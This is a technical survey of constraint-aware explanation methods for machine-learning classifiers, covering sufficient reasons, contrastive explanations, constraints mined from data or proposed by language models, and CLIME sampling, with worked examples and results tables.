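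| Courses taken | Reasons without the rules | Reasons with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| P, A | $\lnot L \land P \land A$ | $\lnot L \land A$ |
| K, P, A | $\lnot L \land P \land A$; $K \land P$ | $\lnot L \land A$; $K$ |
| L, K | $L \land K$ | $K$ |
| L, K, P | $L \land K$; $K \land P$ | $K$ |
| L, K, P, A | $L \land K$; $K \land P$ | $K$ |

For the graduate in the first row, P is unnecessary because everyone who took A must have taken P. The right-hand column also summarises the whole classifier, which invites anyone who took knowledge representation and anyone who took artificial intelligence but not logic. The second rule is strange, which is easier to notice in this column than in the middle one.

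### Explaining "constraint implies decision"

Programs that find sufficient reasons need a function with an output for every input. Gorji and Rubin show that these programs can still be used when some inputs are impossible, if the user gives them the formula "constraint implies decision". This formula is false only for possible inputs that the classifier rejects, so every impossible input counts as approved and can never be a counterexample to a reason for approval. To explain a rejection, the user gives the program "constraint implies rejection" instead, so that impossible inputs count as rejected.

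The formula "constraint and decision", which may seem more natural, counts impossible inputs as rejected, so each reason for an approval must exclude them as well as the inputs that are actually rejected. For the graduate who took only L and K, the formula gives the reason $L \land K \land \lnot A$. The literal $\lnot A$ is needed only because someone with L, K and A but no P would break a university rule. This reason has three literals, compared with two when the program ignores the rules and one when it uses "constraint implies decision".

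Gorji and Rubin also prove that constraints never make the shortest sufficient reason longer. The classifier approves every input that satisfies a sufficient reason from the unconstrained case, including those that can occur, so the term is still an implicant under the constraint. If it is no longer prime, deleting literals until no more can be removed leaves a sufficient reason made from part of the original. The proof does not limit the number of sufficient reasons.

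### Shorter reasons, but more of them

Gorji and Rubin tested the method on decision trees. They trained the first tree on data from 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict whether, after six months, each would have recovered or would be dead or severely disabled. It was right for 75.69% of test patients. The constraint came from the one-hot encoding of the categorical features.

For one patient, the path through the tree contained five conditions. Without the constraint, the only sufficient reason had four: the patient was not in age group 6, not in age group 7, in category 5 for motor response and in category 1 for pupils. The constraint added a reason with three conditions, in which "in age group 1" replaced the two age conditions. "Constraint and decision" gave a single reason that listed the patient's category for five features and a long series of categories that did not apply.

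They also compared the shortest reasons for 5,440 inputs that had no reason with fewer than three conditions. The constraint raised the share with a three-condition reason from 27% to 56% and cut the share that needed five conditions from 44% to 7%. The average shortest reason fell from about 4.2 conditions to 3.5. But these inputs were only 5% of the 109,120 analyzed, and the rest already had reasons with at most two conditions. Because the inputs are combinations of values and far outnumber the patients, the figures don't show how much a typical patient's explanation improves.

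The second tree predicted with 93% accuracy whether X had won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. The data have two columns per square, one for X and one for O. Gorji and Rubin explained a board with X across the top row and O in both bottom corners. One sufficient reason computed without constraints had six conditions: X in all three top squares, no O in two of those squares, and no O in the bottom middle. Adding the constraint that a square cannot hold both marks removed the two conditions about O in the top row. The condition on the bottom middle stayed, although that square does not affect whether the top row wins, so the tree had evidently not learned the rule exactly.

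They then added the rules that X moves first and the players take turns. One of the new reasons was that the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares were empty and O held the bottom-right corner. In a finished game, this does mean that X has won. O cannot have won, because every line through that corner passes through an empty square and O has at most two marks elsewhere. The game cannot be a draw, because the board is not full. But the reason does not mention X's three in a row, and few people would accept it as the explanation.

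Gorji and Rubin report in their 2021 version that this board has 8 reasons without constraints, 11 with the first constraint and 46 with the rules of play. A person given 46 correct reasons still has to choose among them, and Gorji and Rubin offer no way to do so.

### Records that break the constraint

A reason that relies on a constraint guarantees nothing about inputs that violate the constraint. This matters if bad data can reach the model. Suppose a clerk forgets to enter a graduate's probability course, so the record shows only artificial intelligence. The record fits the reason "artificial intelligence but not logic", yet the classifier rejects it. A recruiter who relied on that reason would expect the graduate to be invited. The longer reason, derived without the constraint, also requires probability, so it would not have misled the recruiter.

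Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints are hard, meaning that inputs which break them never appear in the training or test data. This assumption is safe for one-hot columns, which a program generates, and for the rules of a game. It is less safe for information that people type in, or for rules with exceptions, such as a prerequisite that a university sometimes waives. It is also risky for rules learned from data, since the data may not include the exceptions.

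An employer could make the assumption true by checking every record against the constraints before it reaches the model and returning any that fail. This check would catch the clerk's mistake. Without it, giving the longer reason is safer.

### Reasons that cite features the model ignores

Suppose a model approves everyone except husbands and ignores all other features. For an unmarried man, "not a husband" is a sufficient reason. But since every husband is married, "not married" also guarantees approval, and it is just as short. A person given the second reason will wrongly conclude that the model uses marital status. Without constraints on the inputs, a minimal sufficient reason cannot include a feature that the model ignores, because removing that feature never weakens the guarantee.

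Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous. They also identify redundant reasons. In their example, a classifier gives class 1 to anyone who is a woman or pregnant. If only women can be pregnant, the prediction for a pregnant woman has two sufficient reasons, "woman" and "pregnant", and the second is redundant because it is a special case of the first.

The number of unnecessary reasons can be very large. Cooper and Amgoud's general construction applies, for example, to an exam with 20 questions, where students pass if they answer at least 10 correctly, and a classifier that uses only whether the student passed. For a student who answered everything correctly, "passed" is a sufficient reason, but so is each of the 184,756 possible sets of 10 correct answers.

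Their remedy compares reasons by coverage, the set of possible inputs that satisfy a reason. They discard a reason if another reason for the same decision covers all the same inputs and more. "Not a husband" covers unmarried people and wives, while "not married" covers only unmarried people, so the method discards "not married". It also discards "pregnant" in favour of "woman", and all 184,756 sets of 10 correct answers in favour of "passed", because whichever set is chosen, a student can pass without getting all 10 of its questions right.

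A reason that covers more people can be longer. For the head-injury patient, "in age group 1" covers fewer people than "not in age group 6 or 7". Cooper and Amgoud's rule would therefore discard the three-condition reason and keep the four-condition one, which the unconstrained method had already found. Gorji and Rubin keep both because they see no general basis for preferring a short reason to a general one. For a patient who wants to know what the model responded to, the longer reason seems better, since it shows that the prediction would be the same in any age group except the two oldest.

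The filter has two drawbacks. If two features always have the same value, reasons that differ only in which one they cite have the same coverage. Cooper and Amgoud then keep one reason arbitrarily, and it may cite the feature that the model ignores. The filter also breaks the hitting-set duality. With both reasons for the unmarried man's approval, the duality correctly gives one contrastive explanation, which is to change "husband" and "married" together. If only "not a husband" remains, it gives a change to "husband" alone, which would make him an unmarried husband. Anyone deriving contrastive explanations this way has to do so before filtering.

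### How hard the reasons are to compute

One counterexample is enough to refute a sufficient reason, but confirming one may require a search through exponentially many inputs. For classifiers in general, the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no fast method exists unless P = NP. Confirming that a reason survives the coverage filter is harder, because a program must rule out every candidate with greater coverage, and each candidate needs its own search for a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this check is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class that computer scientists believe contains harder problems than co-NP does.

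Such results describe the worst case. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* points out that modern satisfiability solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, so a problem that is hard in theory may be manageable in practice.

Cooper and Amgoud's own solution is to check reasons only against a sample, such as the training data. With $m$ rows and $n$ features, finding a reason takes time proportional to at most $mn^2$, or $m^2n^2$ with the coverage filter. The method also works when nobody can inspect the model. But it treats everything outside the sample as impossible, so the reasons may be false. For example, a sample without a platypus might support "it feeds its young milk" as the reason a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" as the reason an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so one of these reasons must be wrong.

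Decision trees are easier, because a program can find one sufficient reason in polynomial time when there are no constraints. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) examines the case with constraints. Its features are the tests in the tree, which are often related. In the paper's loan example, Alice earns $45,000 and has repaid an earlier loan. Her approval has two sufficient reasons: an income of at least $40,000, or an income of at least $30,000 together with the repaid loan. Bob earns $20,000, and his contrastive explanation is an income of at least $30,000. A method that does not account for the relation between the two thresholds could produce an explanation that requires Bob to earn at least $40,000 while still earning less than $30,000.

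The difficulty depends on the form of the constraints. Horn rules state either that if certain conditions all hold, another must hold (a shape that is both a rectangle and a diamond is a square), or that certain conditions cannot all hold together. Krom rules involve at most two conditions each, such as "a husband is married" or the relation between two income thresholds. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time, "hard" means NP-hard, and "too many" means the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

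| Task for a decision tree | No constraints | Any constraints | Horn rules | Krom rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one sufficient reason | fast | hard | fast | fast |
| Find a shortest sufficient reason | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| List all sufficient reasons | too many | too many | too many | too many |
| Find one contrastive explanation | fast | hard | fast | fast |
| Find a shortest contrastive explanation | fast | hard | hard | fast |
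| List all contrastive explanations | fast | too many | too many | fast |

With arbitrary constraints, finding one explanation is hard even for a decision tree with a single test. Finding a contrastive explanation requires finding an input that fails the test and meets all the constraints, and the constraints alone can make this hard. Gorji and Rubin's reduction does not avoid the problem, because "constraint implies decision" is generally not a decision tree, so the fast methods for trees do not apply to it.

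Small differences in a constraint can matter. "At most one occupation" consists of Krom rules, since it forbids each pair of occupations. "Exactly one occupation" also requires at least one, a rule that involves every occupation. Anyone who leaves one occupation must then enter another, and with several such features the possible combinations multiply. Audemard and colleagues show that the number of shortest contrastive explanations can then be exponential. They suggest using "exactly one" only when the data contain every possible value, as with the colours of a traffic light but probably not those of a shirt.

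State and colleagues left sufficient reasons out of REASONX partly because these are generally hard to compute. These results weaken that argument, since finding a sufficient reason is fast for a single tree with Horn or Krom rules. Their argument about adding constraints later is stronger. The reason $\lnot L \land P \land A$ is minimal until the user adds that A requires P, and a tool that accepts new constraints during a conversation would have to recompute its reasons each time.

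### Counterfactuals that hold over a region

A contrastive explanation guarantees that one suitable change exists, but not that the change still works if something else about the person also changes. Ignatiev and colleagues add this guarantee by specifying which features to change and to what values, which to keep, and which can vary without affecting the new decision.

They illustrate this with a classifier that approves an input if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1, so it rejects (1, 0, 0). One explanation is to change $x_2$ to 1 and keep $x_1$ at 1; $x_3$ can then have any value. Another is to change $x_3$ to 1; $x_1$ and $x_2$ can then have any value.

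The method has three steps:

1. Find a contrastive explanation and an input that shows the changed decision.
2. Find a sufficient reason for the decision on that new input, making sure that it includes all the changed features.
3. Report the other features in that reason as the ones to keep.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using XGBoost models and small neural networks. It succeeded every time, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for XGBoost and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The explanations changed about two features on average. They changed no more features than DiCE's counterfactuals in 87% of comparisons for XGBoost and 80% for the networks.

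The guarantee was much broader for XGBoost, where 58.3% of features were free on average, compared with 17.4% for the networks. In 21.8% of the network cases, no feature was free, so the explanation covered only one input. A further step that moved the new input away from the decision boundary reduced this share to 11.8%. The networks had at most 1,121 parameters, so the running times may not carry over to larger networks.

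The method does not accept domain constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues mention the work of Gorji and Rubin and of Cooper and Amgoud, but define their own explanations over all combinations of values. The guarantee remains correct, because whatever holds for all combinations also holds for the possible ones. But the suggested input may be impossible, and the list of features to keep may be longer than necessary. The method also has no feasibility constraints, so it could suggest a change that no one can make, such as a lower age.

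Domain constraints would not be hard to add. The first step would accept only possible inputs, and the second would ignore impossible counterexamples. However, Ignatiev and colleagues' proof that a suitable sufficient reason always exists would no longer hold, because it relies on inputs that mix old and new values, and a constraint can rule these out. In the earlier example, an unmarried man would have to change both "husband" and "married" for the model to reject him, but "husband" alone is then a sufficient reason for the rejection. The second step would have to keep both changed features and remove only unnecessary features from the rest. Every possible input covered by the explanation would still be guaranteed to get the new decision.

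## Learning the background rules from data

Both REASONX and Gorji and Rubin's method need someone who knows the constraints and can write them down. *PACE* (2026) describes another counterfactual tool that relies on hand-written constraints, and leaves automating them to future work. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) instead looked for if-then rules in the data and measured how those rules change explanations.

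### Finding rules without exceptions

The extraction works as follows:

1. Delete the column that holds the class, because the rules should relate the features to one another and not to the decision.
2. Pick one value of one feature, such as "married", and treat it as the thing to predict.
3. Find the if-then rules that predict this value from the other features, have no exceptions in the data and contain no unnecessary conditions.
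4. Repeat for every other value and feature.
5. Stop when no rules remain or when the search reaches a limit, for example on time, on the number of rules or on their length.

A MaxSAT solver carries out the third step. It takes a list of compulsory and preferred logical conditions and satisfies all the compulsory ones and as many of the preferred ones as it can. The compulsory conditions make each rule fit the data, and the preferred ones keep it short.

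The same rule can take several forms. "A married man is a husband" excludes the same people as "a married person who is not a husband is a woman" and "a man who is not a husband is unmarried". A rule with $k$ parts, counting its conclusion, has $k$ such forms. Once the solver finds one, the method blocks the rest, which makes the search much faster.

### The husband's explanation

Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with six rows from a simplified version of the Adult data and a decision list, which is a series of rules that a program tries in order until one applies:

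1. A school dropout is a lower earner.
2. Someone who works in services is a lower earner.
3. A married husband is a higher earner.
4. A married wife is a higher earner.
5. Everyone else is a lower earner.

The prediction to explain is for a married man with a high-school education who works in sales and is listed as "husband" in the relationship column. The third rule classifies him as a higher earner. Without background knowledge, the only sufficient reason for this prediction consists of his education, occupation, marital status and relationship. Marital status is necessary only because the list would classify an unmarried husband as a lower earner. Changing any one of the four features can reverse the prediction.

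Every husband in the six rows is married, so the method extracts the rule that husbands are married. Given this rule, education, occupation and relationship are sufficient for the prediction without marital status. Changing marital status alone no longer counts as a way to reverse the prediction, because it would produce an unmarried husband.

The rows also support two rules in the other direction, that a married man is a husband and a married woman is a wife. With these added, changing the relationship alone is impossible too, since a married man must remain a husband, so his marital status and relationship have to change together. There are now two sufficient reasons, each with three features: education, occupation, and either marital status or relationship.

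### Shorter reasons and larger changes

Gorji and Rubin proved that constraints never lengthen the shortest sufficient reason for a two-class decision. Yu and colleagues extend the result to any classifier that they can express as logical constraints. They pass the classifier and the rules to a solver together, so they don't need to convert the classifier into a decision diagram, which tends to become enormous as the number of features grows.

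Background rules can instead make contrastive explanations larger. Rules can exclude inputs that receive a different decision but never add new ones, so every contrastive explanation under the rules contains one that holds without them. Some of the original explanations can disappear altogether. Suppose a classifier outputs whether $a + b + c$ is odd, each feature is 0 or 1, and a rule requires $a = b$. Changing $a$ alone would reverse the result, but the rule forces $a$ and $b$ to change together, which never affects whether the sum is odd. The only contrastive explanation under the rule is therefore $c$.

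A shorter reason is not always better. In another example, a classifier approves anyone with at least two of three features, and the applicant has $a$ and $b$ but not $c$. Under the background rules, anyone without $c$ has both $a$ and $b$. "Does not have $c$" is then a sufficient reason for approval, even though lacking $c$ counts against the applicant under the classifier's rule. Cooper and Amgoud's coverage filter would discard this reason, because "has $a$" is also sufficient and covers everyone without $c$ as well as other people.

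### Results on 62 datasets

Yu and colleagues used 24 public datasets and divided the numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions of the datasets. They trained a decision list, an XGBoost model and a binarised neural network (one whose weights and activations take only two values) on each version. Average test accuracy was between 76% and 80%.

They limited the rules to five parts and found an average of 1,964 per dataset. Extraction took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets and less than 50 minutes for the others. They compared their method with Apriori and Eclat, two older algorithms that search for values occurring together. These two performed almost identically, so the main comparison was with Eclat, set to return only rules without exceptions. Eclat failed on four datasets and was usually no faster. It also returned more rules because it cannot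 use "not". If a feature has the values 0, 1 and 2, a rule about "not 0" becomes one rule for 1 and another for 2. Rules from either source had similar effects on the length of explanations.

The table shows the average number of features in the shortest sufficient reason, before and after adding the rules. COMPAS and Recidivism are datasets about reoffending, and Lending is about loans.

| Dataset | Decision list | XGBoost | Binarised network |
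|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

On Adult, the average size of the smallest contrastive explanation grew from 1.00 to 1.60 features for the decision list, from 1.10 to 2.13 for XGBoost and from 1.40 to 2.15 for the network. In a few cases across the 62 datasets, the smallest explanation grew from one feature to 14. Several of those 14 changes may describe a single event, as when marriage changes both marital status and relationship, so the list may be more useful as advice than its length suggests.

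The rules had little effect on the time taken to compute sufficient reasons. On average, a reason took 1 millisecond with the rules and 2 without them for decision lists, 82 and 80 for XGBoost, and 152 and 196 for the networks. Contrastive explanations became slower, most noticeably for XGBoost, which went from 97 to 151 milliseconds. LIME took almost 4 seconds for a decision list and 16 for a network, while SHAP took 43 seconds for a decision list and 3 minutes for a network, but only 6 milliseconds for XGBoost. All these models are small, and the largest network had hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 units.

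### Grading LIME, SHAP and Anchors again

Yu and colleagues also used the rules to reassess three popular explanation methods. They took the features that LIME and SHAP scored as supporting the decision, and the features in the rule Anchors produced. They counted an explanation as correct if its features guaranteed the decision, first for all inputs and then only for inputs that satisfied the learned rules.

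| Method | Correct without rules: decision list / XGBoost / network | Correct with rules: decision list / XGBoost / network |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1% / 38.3% / 8.2% | 31.1% / 60.6% / 47.9% |
| SHAP | 49.5% / 72.9% / 58.9% | 91.7% / 93.8% / 95.0% |
| Anchors | 24.0% / 13.9% / 6.6% | 73.9% / 73.0% / 70.1% |

The explanations were the same in both tests. Their scores rose because the rules excluded many of the counterexamples, so much of the apparent error came from people who do not exist, or at least do not appear in the data. But excluding inputs can never lower the scores, even when the rules are false. A false rule can exclude a real person who should have counted as a counterexample, which makes the explanation look better than it is.

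The test is also stricter than the standard these methods were designed to meet. LIME and SHAP are not meant to identify features that guarantee the decision, and Anchors allows its rules some exceptions, but an explanation fails this test if it has even one exception. SHAP scores highly partly because its explanations list many features, and a longer list is more likely to guarantee a decision. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained features that Yu and colleagues could remove without losing the guarantee.

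### When a rule without exceptions is false

The six example rows contain two people with a master's degree, and both are wives, so the rule "anyone with a master's degree is a wife" has no exceptions in these data. A larger sample would contain exceptions, but every sample lacks some rare combinations that do exist in the world.

One of the paper's worked examples concerns a separated man who lives outside a family. It relies on such a rule, which states that all men who live outside a family are separated. In reality, some are divorced, widowed or never married. The explanation is still sensible because it needs only the weaker fact that these men are not married to someone they live with, but the method has no way to distinguish the true part of the rule from the false part.

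Yu and colleagues tested the rules by learning them on part of each dataset and checking them on the rest. On average, the rules held for about 99% of the new rows. This figure is less reassuring than it seems, for two reasons.

- A rule counts as holding for everyone to whom it does not apply. If a rule applies to 2% of people and is wrong about half of them, it still scores 99%.
- Small error rates add up over many rules. With 2,000 rules that each fail for 0.9% of people, the average person breaks 18 of them. These violations may be concentrated among a few unusual people, whose explanations would suffer most.

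When a person breaks one of the rules, the same features can count as a sufficient reason for opposite decisions. For example, a married man who lives with his parents may have "own child" in the relationship column. If the rules require every married man to be a husband, they permit no input with his combination of sex, marital status and relationship. Those three features then count as a sufficient reason for his approval, and would equally count as one for his rejection, because no permitted input can be a counterexample to either. The theorems in the paper assume that the person satisfies all the rules. A tool could ensure this by dropping any rule that the person breaks before computing the explanation.

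Learned rules can also turn a social pattern into a constraint. If all the nurses in a dataset are women, the method can learn that every nurse is a woman, and an explanation could then no longer change a nurse's sex without changing her occupation. State and colleagues used REASONX to test for discrimination by changing only sensitive features. With the learned rule added, this test would miss a model that rejects a female nurse's loan but would approve it if she were a man.

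Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may be inconsistent with unseen data, and suggest discarding those that do badly on a test set. This removes some rules that reflect accidents of sampling, but not those that reflect a pattern shared by the training and test sets, such as one peculiar to a hospital that supplied both.

### Showing people the rules

Their other safeguard lets people inspect the rules behind an explanation. The procedure first checks whether the sufficient reason holds without any rules. If it does not, the procedure goes through the rules one by one and removes each rule that the remaining ones make unnecessary. For the husband, only "a husband is married" would remain, which a person can quickly judge.

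This is far more practical than reviewing 2,000 rules in advance, and most of the rules the procedure returns are fairly short. On Adult, over 95% had at most five parts. On Recidivism, however, between 26% and 29% were longer, and rules with six or seven parts are harder to judge. Several minimal lists of rules may also support the same reason. The procedure returns only one of them, depending on the order in which it tries the rules.

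Inspection works best when the rule is common knowledge. An applicant can confirm that husbands are married, but probably cannot tell whether everyone with a certain loan type and repayment history is over 30. A bank employee might know, but might have less reason than the applicant to object to a false rule. Yu and colleagues did not test whether people notice false rules.

The procedure is also less useful for contrastive explanations. Yu and colleagues write that a similar procedure, which checks that the decision can still change under fewer rules, would work for them. But removing rules never prevents a change that was possible before, so by this check every explanation would appear to use no rules. The applicant needs to know which rules excluded the smaller changes. If a false rule excluded the easiest change, the applicant cannot tell from the explanation that this option existed.

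### Rules that compare records

More recent work learns other kinds of constraint, the simplest of which is a range for each feature. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) sets each limit at the most extreme value in the data or three standard deviations from the mean, whichever is further out. These limits rarely exclude real values, but they can be too loose. If the mean age is 40 and the standard deviation is 14, the lower limit is −2 or lower, which allows negative ages. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) learns a graph of how features depend on one another, and warns that wrong or missing links can make the constraints too strict or too permissive.

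*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that can compare two records. A denial constraint is a combination of conditions that must never occur together. For example, one constraint for New York homes is that no home may have more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type but a smaller floor area. A counterfactual must satisfy this constraint when compared with every home in the data.

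They checked DiCE's counterfactuals against such constraints on four datasets. All of the counterfactuals broke at least one constraint on Adult and on a synthetic tax dataset, as did 97.1% on the New York homes and 55.9% on a larger census dataset. On Adult, all the counterfactuals from four methods designed to produce plausible inputs also broke at least one constraint.

Their own method moves each of DiCE's counterfactuals to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. If that point no longer reverses the decision, the method runs DiCE again from there. The method guarantees that no result breaks a constraint. Averaged over ten cases per dataset, its counterfactuals were less than 10% further from the original than DiCE's on Adult and the tax data, and up to about 31% further on the census data. Each record adds its own constraints. The census data produced over 7 million in total,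 and the search there took about five minutes even after heavy optimisation.

For Adult and the New York homes, the authors selected the meaningful constraints from those a mining program found and added some of their own. For the census data, the program found 2,566 constraints, and the authors used 200 of them at random. The 55.9% therefore depends on that sample, and a larger one could only have increased it.

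The housing example also shows how one record can distort a learned constraint. The data contain a Brooklyn condo with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and only 704 square feet. Because of this record, the rule about floor area excludes any condo with one bedroom and one bathroom that is larger than 704 square feet, although 750 square feet is ordinary for such a condo. Yet the final counterfactuals include a condo with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because no constraint forbids it.

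Asael and colleagues argue that overly specific rules do little harm because they only narrow the set of permitted counterfactuals and never admit an invalid one. This is right if the aim is to avoid impossible counterfactuals. But narrowing the set can hurt someone who wants advice, because the excluded counterfactual might have been the easiest to achieve.

### Asking a language model

Data alone cannot show whether a pattern is a rule that must hold or a coincidence. Column names and descriptions provide further evidence, which a language model can use. From the names alone, it can propose that a delivery date must not precede the order date. It can also propose plausible rules that are false, so three 2026 studies check the model's proposals against the data. These studies aim to generate realistic synthetic data, not explanations, but both tasks need the same kind of constraint.

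*Synthesis Without Training* (2026) discards or downgrades any proposed rule that too few real rows satisfy, and keeps the list short enough for an expert to review. In *From Noisy Oracles to Useful Constraints*, Afonja, Cüppers and Fritz also select a subset of the verified rules that keeps the synthetic data useful. With four language models and three datasets, they reduced violations to almost zero. When a language model had proposed good rules, the results approached those from expert-written constraints.

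*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) measured the quality of the rules more directly. Its system asks a language model to propose equations, linear inequalities, and dependencies between categories, and a program tests each proposed rule on every row. If a rule fails on more than 0.5% of the rows it applies to, the program returns up to 20 counterexamples, and the model has three chances to revise the rule. A dependency must also apply to at least 0.5% of all rows. Yu and colleagues' accuracy figure lacks this safeguard against rules based on a handful of people.

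Zhao and colleagues tested the system on one dataset per kind of rule, with 12 equations, 17 inequalities and 13 dependencies that they had identified beforehand. The learned rules had to distinguish valid rows from rows that violated these constraints. The table compares the full system with a single request to the same model, without any checks.

| Kind of rule | GPT-5.6 Luna: single request | GPT-5.6 Luna: full system | Claude Sonnet 5: single request | Claude Sonnet 5: full system |
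|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 97.5% | 100% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| Linear inequalities | 84.2% | 91.7% | 81.5% | 95.9% |
| Dependencies | 72.1% | 98.7% | 72.1% | 98.2% |

The models did well on equations even without checks, but needed the most help with dependencies, which require knowing which categories occur together in the table. The full system also made several rounds of requests, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from checking. In a separate test on news data, removing the counterexamples cut the average number of accepted rules from 46 to 19, which suggests that the counterexamples help.

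These figures may be optimistic for a bank's own records. The models received detailed descriptions of every column, which many organisations do not have. The datasets were also public, so the models may have been trained on them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) raises this concern about a related task and builds artificial test problems to avoid it.

Checking rules against the data removes those the data contradict, but not those that are true in the data and false elsewhere. A language model might never propose some of these, such as the rule that everyone with a master's degree is a wife. But it might also propose a stereotype that biased data then confirm. Zhao and colleagues warn that their constraints may encode historical bias and need review by someone who knows the field. That review is easier than writing the rules from scratch or judging thousands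 of mined ones. The inequalities are already in a form that REASONX accepts, although none of the three studies tested whether such rules improve an explanation.

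## CLIME: sampling only inputs that satisfy the constraints

Yu and colleagues wrote their model as logical constraints and gave it to a solver along with their rules. Many models are too large to write this way. LIME can explain any model because it only runs the model on altered inputs, so background knowledge has to enter through the choice of those inputs. CLIME is a version of LIME that generates only inputs the user's constraints allow.

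### How LIME perturbs an input

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the standard software does with numerical features:

1. Divide each feature's range into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data.
2. Make an altered copy of the input by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from that bin.
3. Mark each feature of the copy 1 if it falls in the same bin as the original, and 0 if it does not.
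4. Run the model on the copy, and give the copy more weight the more bins match.
5. After 5,000 copies, fit a linear model that predicts the output from the marks. Its coefficients are the scores.

A copy that differs from the original in $k$ of $d$ features has a weight of $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is $\sqrt{0.75d}$ by default. With ten features, a copy that matches the original in none of them has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a perfect match. Only about one copy in a million matches the original in all ten. The scores therefore depend mostly on inputs quite unlike the original, although the explanation is supposed to be local.

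LIME draws each feature separately, so the copies it generates don't preserve correlations in the training data. This does little harm if the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the scores are then proportional to the model's coefficients, and that a feature the model ignores scores zero, apart from random noise. Drawing features separately causes problems when the effect of one feature depends on another.

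Suppose two models predict whether a bank's client will open a savings account. One feature records whether the bank has contacted the client before, and another records whether an earlier contact had a known outcome. Without an earlier contact there is no outcome, and we can assume that the bank always records an outcome after a contact.

| Earlier contact | Known outcome | Can it occur? | Model A | Model B |
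|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| no | yes | no | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| yes | no | no | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Models A and B agree on every client who can exist, so any difference between their explanations comes from the impossible rows. If we fit a linear model to all four rows with equal weight, "no known outcome" looks more important for model A, with a score of −0.6 against +0.2 for "no earlier contact". For model B the two scores are swapped, so "no earlier contact" looks more important.

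Without those rows, the two models get the same explanation, but it is incomplete. The two features now always change together, so any two scores that add up to −0.4 fit perfectly. Constraints can remove the false difference between the models, but they can't determine each feature's score when the features never vary separately.

### Moving altered inputs back into the allowed region

Deutch and Frost (2019), in *Constraints-based explanations of classifications*, let users set constraints on the altered inputs, taken from the database's rules or from an expert. Their technical report, *Explaining White-box Classifications to Data Scientists*, expresses most of these constraints as linear inequalities. The method searches for a small change to the input that makes the model more or less confident in a given class, and uses the features that had to change as the explanation.

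The method alternates between two steps. "Perturb" moves the input toward the desired class, ignoring the constraints. "Project" then moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies them. In one example, the input is (2, 3, 6), and the first feature must be at least 1 lower than the second. Perturbing gives (4, 3, 6), which is in the desired class but violates the constraint. Projecting gives (3, 4, 6), which satisfies the constraint but is no longer in the desired class, so the method needs another round.

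Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, name three limits of this approach:

- The perturb step needs access to the inside of the model, and each type of model needs its own version.
- The two steps may never settle on an answer. Deutch and Frost acknowledge this, but found that a few rounds were usually enough.
- Linear inequalities are a restrictive language for constraints.

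The last objection needs qualifying, because linear inequalities can express any logical rule about zero-one columns if the solver keeps the columns at 0 or 1. REASONX does this with *husband ≤ married*. The projection in the technical report, however, treats features as continuous numbers, so it would move an unmarried husband, coded (1, 0), to (0.5, 0.5), which satisfies the inequality but does not describe a possible person.

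### Sampling from a formula

CLIME generates only allowed inputs, so it needs no projection step. The user writes the constraints as a Boolean formula, which combines true-or-false statements about features with "and", "or" and "not". These statements are LIME's zero-one marks, and an input is allowed if its marks make the formula true.

Running LIME and discarding the copies that break the rules would be simpler, but this fails when few copies satisfy the rules. For example, almost no random setting of the 15 occupation columns in the Adult data gives a person exactly one occupation.

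CLIME instead uses a program that draws directly from the formula's solutions. One such program, WAPS, draws every solution with exactly the same probability. Another, UniGen3, is almost uniform. If the formula has $N$ solutions, UniGen3 draws each with a probability between $1/((1+\varepsilon)N)$ and $(1+\varepsilon)/N$, where the user chooses $\varepsilon$.

CLIME then translates each solution $z'$ back into an ordinary input $z$ and runs the model $f$ on it. As in LIME, it fits a linear model $g$ that minimises

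$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\pi_x(z)$ weights each input by its closeness to the original input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In practice, CLIME follows the procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues, which selects a fixed number of features, such as five, and then fits their coefficients.

Like LIME, CLIME works with any model. The formula also makes it easy to control how far the samples stray from the original, for example by requiring a minimum number of features to keep their original values.

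The translation from marks to numbers is a weak point because many ages share a bin and CLIME picks one of them at random. If a bin runs from 30 to 40, CLIME can't enforce a rule that students are under 35, so the bins must have boundaries wherever the rules do. Arithmetic relations are harder still. REASONX can express an exchange rate between two columns in one equation, but a Boolean formula over bins can only approximate it.

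### The bank-marketing example

Shrotri and colleagues demonstrate CLIME on records from a bank's telephone campaign. The model predicts whether a client will subscribe to a term deposit, a savings account with a fixed term. They take four integrity constraints from Deutch and Frost:

- A client has had no earlier contact if and only if the time since the last contact is undefined.
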